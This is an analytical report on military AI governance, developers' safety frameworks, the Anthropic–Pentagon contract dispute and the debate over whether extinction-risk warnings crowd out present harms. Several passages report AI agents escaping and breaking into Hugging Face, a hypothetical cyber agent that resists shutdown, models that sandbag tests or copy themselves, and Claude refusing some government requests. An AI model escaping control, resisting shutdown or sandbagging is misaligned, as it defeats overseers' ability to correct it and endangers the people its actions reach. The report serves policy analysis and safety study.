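The Netherlands, with South Korea, held the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the first summit on general AI, at Bletchley Park. Nearly 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons.

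South Korea had also hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May of that year. It held two international meetings on the dangers of AI within four months, one civilian and one military, so a lack of hosts willing to take on both subjects does not explain why they were kept separate.

Support fell sharply at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. They affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, but did not ban anything.

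The principles would have restricted the United States no more than its own Directive 3000.09 already did, so their content probably does not fully explain its refusal. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies played a part. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants limits but fears that its rivals will ignore them.

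Two weeks later, 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including both powers that had not endorsed the A Coruña text. The two summits are not fully comparable, because New Delhi was much larger and its declaration committed governments to less. Still, the endorsements show that governments would sign a text on AI in February 2026 if it did not cover their armed forces.

### What falls between the forums

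Separate forums for autonomous weapons and general AI let lawyers who know the rules of war assess proportionality in an attack while engineers assess whether a model is deceiving its testers, tasks that require different expertise. Keeping the subjects apart also makes agreement easier. China and the United States might not have signed at Bletchley Park if the text had restricted their weapons.

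The objection is that some dangers fall under both military AI and loss of control. For example, a defence ministry could build a cyber agent on a general-purpose model and send it into an enemy's network. The agent could then spread to civilian hospitals and resist attempts to stop it.

| Forum or text | Would it cover the agent? |
|---|---|
| Paris Statement | No, because it is limited to civil uses |
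| UN scientific panel | No, because its mandate is non-military |
| CCW talks | Probably not, since the agent is software and not designed to kill |
| International AI Safety Report | It covers the model's capabilities, but has no section on military use |
| REAIM | Yes, but its principles are voluntary and the largest military powers did not endorse the 2026 text |

The agent would also fall outside the EU's AI Act and the US directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes cyber capabilities. The forum that fits it best therefore has the least support from the states most able to build such an agent.

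*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* proposes that war could also make loss of control more likely, by raising the chance that someone deploys a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its operators want. War may also increase the harm such a system does. An army under attack has a reason to skip tests. The paper presents this as its most speculative hypothesis, with little direct evidence. But it matches the third condition that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control, because an AI system has more opportunity to do harm in a military network or an armed drone than it would have in most offices.

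The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment covered civilian AI. Armies have more reason to keep failures secret, so researchers who study loss of control may never hear about the most informative cases.

The objection is persuasive for general-purpose AI used by militaries, but much less so for most autonomous weapons in use today. A munition that homes in on radar signals has little in common with a model that hides its abilities from testers, and a joint forum would add nothing to talks about such munitions. Merging the forums would give up the advantages of separate ones to address a fairly small overlap.

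A narrower change would deal with most of that overlap. Governments could let the UN panel and the safety report cover how general-purpose models behave in military use, without requiring either to address which weapons should be legal. The Seoul ministers' description of models that evade oversight would apply unchanged to a military system. Armies would have to share some test results, though, and the vote in A Coruña suggests that the most important armies would not do so voluntarily.

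## Developers' safety frameworks and military-use rules

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Companies also have usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model, and contracts with large customers, which can tighten or relax those rules. The risks of general AI appear mostly in the frameworks, while autonomous weapons appear in usage policies and contracts, if anywhere.

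### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names the kinds of harm it worries about and sets capability thresholds for each. Each threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the harm much more likely. The developer tests its models against the thresholds and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a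 highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that they can estimate how much a determined attacker could get from it. Most tests are automated, but OpenAI can add expert interviews or laboratory studies. An internal advisory group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

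In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

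OpenAI tested that monitoring on a recording of the July break-in. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the test.

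Developers largely interpret these promises themselves. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks, only eight of which include conditions for halting development.

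### Which risks have thresholds

The table lists the main categories in four public frameworks. Anthropic's thresholds are those it described in March 2025.

| Developer | Framework | Categories with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CBRN weapons; automated AI research |
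| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack |

Autonomous weapons are not among these categories, nor are they on OpenAI's second list, which covers dangers that the company studies but does not yet consider ready for thresholds. That list includes models that copy themselves, models that deliberately do badly on tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

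Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of the company's most advanced models. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some categories. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the same update merged automated AI research with misalignment. The merger makes sense because a model that does most of a company's research has many chances to act against the company's wishes. The analysis is positive about the update overall but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

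Anthropic has changed its promises the most. The first version of its policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now puts more emphasis on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of them.

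In these frameworks, "weapons risk" mainly means that a model might help someone make CBRN weapons. The developer has a threshold, tests and required safeguards for when a student asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. But if an army asks the same model to pick out soldiers in video from an armed drone, the developer has only a usage policy and a contract, and neither requires the developer to measure how well the model tells soldiers from civilians.

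In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so no level of persuasive ability now triggers safeguards under it. The company decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and left it to usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, though it still studies the subject. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers the four risks named in the EU's code of practice, including harmful manipulation. Regulators thus brought a risk closely related to persuasion back into OpenAI's formal assessments, but they are unlikely to do the same for autonomous weapons, because the EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

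### Google, OpenAI and Meta relax their rules

Google made the best-known promise on weapons. In 2018 several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was supplying AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies made mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Hagendorff gave these principles a military mark. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

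The pledge covered weapons of every kind, not just autonomous ones, but people could dispute whether it applied to software that only helped a person find a target. It had some effect. Google let its Maven contract lapse and withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not rule out any weapon by name.

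In January 2024, OpenAI dropped the general ban on military use from its usage policy, which had prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still barred customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to secure widely used software. That December it agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Its charter's broad promise to avoid harmful uses did not change.

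Meta took a third approach, deciding who could use its Llama models for military purposes by who the customer was rather than by what they wanted to do. The Llama licence prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors while keeping the ban for everyone else.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Early in 2026 the two sides clashed over the contract's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

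Anthropic's concern about surveillance was privacy. Its argument about weapons, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), was that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A more reliable model might therefore satisfy Anthropic, but not someone who rejects these weapons because a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity.

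The department thought the government should decide which lawful missions to carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". As under secretary, he also helps decide whether to approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The department also worried that a model with built-in limits might fail during an operation. Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. None of those tasks involved an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

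Anthropic and the department both based their arguments on the unpredictability of models. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people, and the department feared that it would refuse an order to attack.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, four days after announcing that he would. The label, usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. By then OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department. The passage OpenAI published allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike. As a further safeguard,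 OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud and not on weapons themselves.

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of them, a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her as saying the government acted out of a "desire to make a public example".

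On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to act against an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

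Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion was still in force at that point.

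The two sides still disagreed about what Anthropic had refused. Michael said on television on 20 November that the company's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those go well beyond Anthropic's two exceptions, and the passage PJ Media quotes from the majority opinion mentions only lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms. In 2024 the company let some government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but kept its ban on designing or using weapons. If Anthropic's account is right, it had already dropped most of that ban for the Pentagon before the talks failed.

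The ruling could also affect safeguards unrelated to military use. Training models to refuse is one of the main protections in OpenAI's framework against people who want to make biological weapons, and the majority treated the ability to train in such limits as part of the security risk. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This fear is probably exaggerated for biological weapons, since the department has no evident reason to object to those refusals, but it is more realistic for limits on cyberattacks, which armies want to carry out.

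Warnings about general AI also came up in the case. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a Trump-aligned group had cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced models in support of the Pentagon. When a company publicly warns that its technology could be catastrophic, it gives the government an argument against leaving that technology under the company's control.

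### Who causes the harm, or who pays?

OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users who exploit a model and against misaligned models that cause harm by themselves. An army that lawfully uses an autonomous weapon fits neither case, because the army breaks no law and the model follows its instructions. Autonomous weapons may be missing from the frameworks because developers designed the frameworks to stop malicious users and misaligned models.

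In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold that seems to contradict this, because it treats some governments as dangerous users. It covers models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. But treaties ban biological and chemical weapons and restrict the spread of nuclear ones, whereas no treaty bans autonomous weapons. The explanation still holds if what matters is whether the customer is acting lawfully, rather than whether it is a state.

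The dates count against the rival explanation that companies left autonomous weapons out of their frameworks so that they could sell to armies. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, while its usage policy still banned military use, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, while Google's weapons pledge was in force. Neither company needed to leave out autonomous weapons to protect sales that its other rules forbade. Google is the better evidence because it kept its pledge for another nine months, while OpenAI lifted its ban only weeks after publishing its framework and may already have been planning to.

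OpenAI's own criteria would have allowed it to include autonomous weapons but did not require it to. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Autonomous weapons could arguably meet four of these criteria, since a large swarm could kill thousands of people and testers could measure how well a model recognises targets. Newness is harder to show, because the Harpy could attack radars by itself decades before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI also counts a harm as new if advanced AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for different attackers, and cheap drones that recognise people might qualify.

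Commercial interest better explains why the usage rules changed. Google, OpenAI and Meta all relaxed theirs between January 2024 and February 2025, when the Pentagon was becoming a more important customer for AI and nothing had happened to make weapons less dangerous. Their stated reasons, about democracies and national security, may be sincere, but the companies would have had a motive to give them even if they weren't.

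Anthropic is the obvious exception. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed the figure. The contract was small for a company that raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November 2026, and Anthropic may not have expected the designation when it first refused. It may also have hoped to win over customers and staff who disliked military work. Even so, it kept refusing after the department threatened it, when giving way would have been cheaper in the short run.

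Three days before Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development, but it continued to refuse two military uses. This does not necessarily mean that the company ranked autonomous weapons above the risks of general AI, because the two promises carried different business risks. Anthropic risked losing some customers by refusing the military uses, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing development.

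Developers do sometimes accept setbacks because of the dangers in their frameworks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain that decision, though another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would also have been bad for business.

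The lawfulness of the customer therefore explains fairly well why the frameworks began without autonomous weapons, but not as well why nobody added them later. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework in February 2025, the month in which Google dropped its pledge. Until then, Google's principles had covered autonomous weapons, which the framework left out. Google could have moved the subject into the framework, with a threshold and tests, but did not.

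## Does attention to general AI crowd out present harms?

Developers' safety frameworks contain tests for dangers linked to general AI but none for autonomous weapons. Some critics blame gaps like this on worry about general AI, because officials, funders and journalists who give time to a danger that may never arrive cannot give that time to people whom AI already harms. This is a claim about crowding out, meaning that more attention to one problem has caused less attention to another. In 2023 people argued for and against it with great confidence and very little evidence.

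Experiments since then have found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction make readers less worried about present harms. There is much less evidence on governments and funders, and hardly any on autonomous weapons, partly because both sides of the 2023 dispute left those weapons out.

### The letters of 2023

The dispute became prominent with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace humanity, and loss of control over civilization.

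Among the research they cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she had founded. DAIR (2023) said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was a little unfair, since the signatories had raised concerns about propaganda and jobs, and had asked for companies to be liable for harm. DAIR agreed with some of their recommendations but thought talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes another co-author, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't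 have."

The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, among the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the release that people must also deal with the harms AI was already causing, so he evidently thought they could address both.

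The editors of Nature disagreed in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), they described warnings of extinction as fearmongering and suggested that these warnings helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Autonomous weapons are missing from the pause letter, DAIR's list of harms and the statement on extinction, which mentions nuclear war only as a comparison. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned against these weapons since 2015, so indifference does not explain why the pause letter omits them. But the omissions mean that "present harms" in this dispute usually meant bias, misinformation and bad working conditions. Evidence about whether general AI distracts people from those harms may not apply to weapons.

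### The case for present harms

Those who prioritize present harms can point to people AI has already hurt, whereas nobody knows whether general AI will ever hurt anyone. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls a focus on imagined long-term risks a "disservice" to people the technology affects today.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* sets out the argument about attention more fully. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can dominate public debate even if nobody intends it to. The essay includes military misuse of AI among present concerns. It also argues that a flawed, fairly unintelligent system connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligent one. If so, work on present systems would also prevent some of the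 worst outcomes, and its supporters do not have to prove that general AI is impossible.

In their 2024 conference paper *Position*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues say autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. They mainly fear that governments will start wars more readily when machines fight in place of their soldiers.

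The weakest part of the case is the suspicion that warnings of extinction serve companies. A warning can be true even if a company benefits from it. Such warnings can also backfire on the company, as Anthropic's did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

A bigger gap is that knowing one harm will affect thousands of people does not settle how to weigh it against a small chance of a harm that would affect everyone.

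### The case for general AI

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the answer follows from ordinary risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

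Even a one in 10,000 chance of extinction would amount to 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that could destroy humanity. He concludes that dismissing the danger requires far stronger evidence than taking it seriously.

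Two further reasons support starting early. The first is that humanity could recover from a biased hiring program but not from extinction, so it would have no second chance to get the rules right. The second is that rules take time to negotiate. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty after twelve years, and a government that waits for clear proof that general AI is dangerous may not have that long.

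An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution if someone describes a large enough disaster. Price accepts the general point but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that leading AI researchers are among those warning of the danger. Their warnings are still disputed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines two prominent warnings from that year, in which an "intelligence explosion" leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. The disaster requires every step, so a critic can greatly lower its estimated probability by showing that one step is extremely unlikely.

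Price's principle sets a low bar for taking general AI seriously. It does not show that general AI should come first, though some of its users might like it to. Price himself wants researchers and regulators to deal with both kinds of risk.

### Why not both?

Prunkl and Whittlestone report that Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". In 2018 he proposed that the camps stop competing and work together to make all AI more beneficial to society. The following year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two sets of problems are connected, because decisions about a technology now can constrain later ones. For instance, if governments get used to companies testing their own products in secret, they may find it hard to insist on outside inspectors once the products are more dangerous.

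Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the camps could support the same policy without agreeing on why. They borrowed the idea from legal scholarship, which calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One person might support compulsory audits to catch discrimination and another to catch deceptive models. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher also argued in 2023 for dealing with the two kinds of risk together, and Price cites them for the point that splitting the work too sharply wastes resources. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that fixing today's problems could help prevent extinction.

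In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both current harms and future threats.

Addressing autonomous weapons and general AI together works well for audits, incident reports and liability, which are useful for both. It helps less when an official has time for only one meeting and must choose between the two subjects. It also offers little on most autonomous weapons now in use, because a limit on how long a missile may search for tanks does nothing to prevent a loss of control over general AI.

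### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

A more specific argument, debated online in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, gives three reasons to care about autonomous weapons. It addresses people who worry about existential risk and regard the weapons as a side issue.

Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would be practice for negotiating limits on general AI, because with either technology rivals may race to build it, keep their work secret and end up with systems they cannot predict. Civilian bodies often leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they don't learn how to get rival armies to cooperate.

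Some autonomous weapons could also become weapons of mass destruction. If small armed drones cost $100 each, half of them missed, and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost the attacker $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million and would not require an army or a nuclear programme.

Finally, autonomous weapons might make war more likely, including nuclear war. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing soldiers with machines would save 50,000 lives in a war, and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. The machines would, on average, cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000 (50,000 divided by a billion).

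Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, accept the first and third reasons but doubt the second. They find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists what that would probably take: general AI arriving late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones that cost less than $1 (compared with $100 in the calculation above), defences that lag behind, and armies that adopt swarms as a strategic weapon able to kill civilians. Because of the first condition, people who expect general AI sooner have less reason to expect a catastrophe from drones alone.

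Experience since then supports a middle position. An online commenter pointed out that three years after the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, its film about swarms of tiny killer drones, no such swarms had appeared, although people had described them as cheap and feasible. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft worth $7 billion. But people still piloted most of the drones remotely, with on-board targeting as a fallback, according to Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*. Cheap drones can clearly do enormous damage, but this attack was far from one person killing a city's population.

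This rehearsal for cooperation has gone badly so far. Supporters of the argument expected military powers to cooperate most easily on autonomous weapons, since the public disliked them and no strong lobby wanted them. But by November 2026 there was no treaty, and the Pentagon was planning a command for autonomous warfare. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first US directive on the weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a total ban was unrealistic because armies had strong incentives to use them.

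However, states' failure to ban autonomous weapons may be weak evidence of how they would handle general AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that the weapons states have banned tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. Autonomous weapons are useful to armies, but a general AI that ignores its operators would not be, so states might find it easier to ban. They would still have to agree on which systems would be uncontrollable before anyone built one.

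The third reason is the most persuasive, because even a slight increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh most benefits of autonomous weapons. But nobody has measured that increase, and the reasoning applies at least as well to other military AI. For example, Clarke and Whittlestone also worry that planning software, which is not an autonomous weapon, could wrongly warn of an imminent attack.

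Some people in this community think the weapons are the distraction. Critics of *Slaughterbots* complained that it drew attention away from AI that improves itself without limit. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should not spend effort on a ban. These critics share *Nature*'s assumption that attention is scarce, but fear that autonomous weapons, rather than general AI, will take too much of it.

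### What alarming headlines did to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, each of whom took part only once. They report the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

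Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

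Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that a change at least that large would arise by chance, adjusted for the many comparisons in the studies. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

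| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
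| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second study fell, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such fall. Its published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

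Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

Hoes and Gilardi name ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate harms that worried people most. Their article doesn't mention weapons, but the plans they registered before each study list every statement that participants rated. Unless those statements included weapons, the result isn't direct evidence of whether fear of general AI makes people care less about weapons. Such fear might even make people care more, since both subjects involve machines that kill people.

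*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which is more than they can support. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing awareness of present problems.

### Why officials may behave differently from readers

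Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give two dangers a score of nine each, whereas an official preparing a two-day summit has to leave something out. The experiments also included a ranking task, which forces people to choose, but the published article reports only the ratings.

Officials also face pressures that a survey can't reproduce. A survey participant reads five headlines once, while a minister may hear from the heads of AI companies for months. A ministry may also move its best technical staff to whichever subject the prime minister has mentioned. As a result, nobody in a department could have time to work on autonomous weapons, even if every official there still believes they are dangerous.

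Attention to general AI can also help efforts to address present harms. Alarm about general AI might persuade a government to hire more people who understand AI, some of whom then work on the risks of autonomous weapons. Attention to one danger could bring money and staff to both, or take them from subjects unrelated to AI.

Crowding out is most likely when two problems draw on the same limited resource. The summit at Bletchley Park could have drawn diplomats' preparation time, a minister's interest or a foundation's money away from autonomous weapons, but it could not take meeting days from the UN weapons talks, which have their own. Charli Carpenter's research on campaigns suggests that crowding out could also happen if a gatekeeper such as Human Rights Watch focused its AI work on superintelligence, because smaller groups and donors might follow it away from weapons.

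### Evidence from governments

Attention to extinction risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, so if it crowded out other work, the decline should have appeared afterwards. There is little sign of one in the main American AI policy that year, Biden's October executive order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. But the order left military AI to a separate memorandum, so its breadth isn't evidence about whether autonomous weapons received less attention.

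The Bletchley summit gives more support to the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk concerned extreme dangers. The British organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with them better. This division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies have enough time and money, which a summit's organisers cannot guarantee.

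Official attention to autonomous weapons rose during the same months. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on them on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. A month later, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons published its report. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a different Lords committee, which studied language models, said exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers. That committee listed cyberattacks and disinformation among the nearer dangers. Parliament could discuss weapons and general AI at the same time because it gave the work to separate committees.

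These events suggest that general AI did not push autonomous weapons off the agenda altogether, but it may still have reduced the attention they received. The UN resolution and the Lords inquiry also built on work that began before the pause letter.

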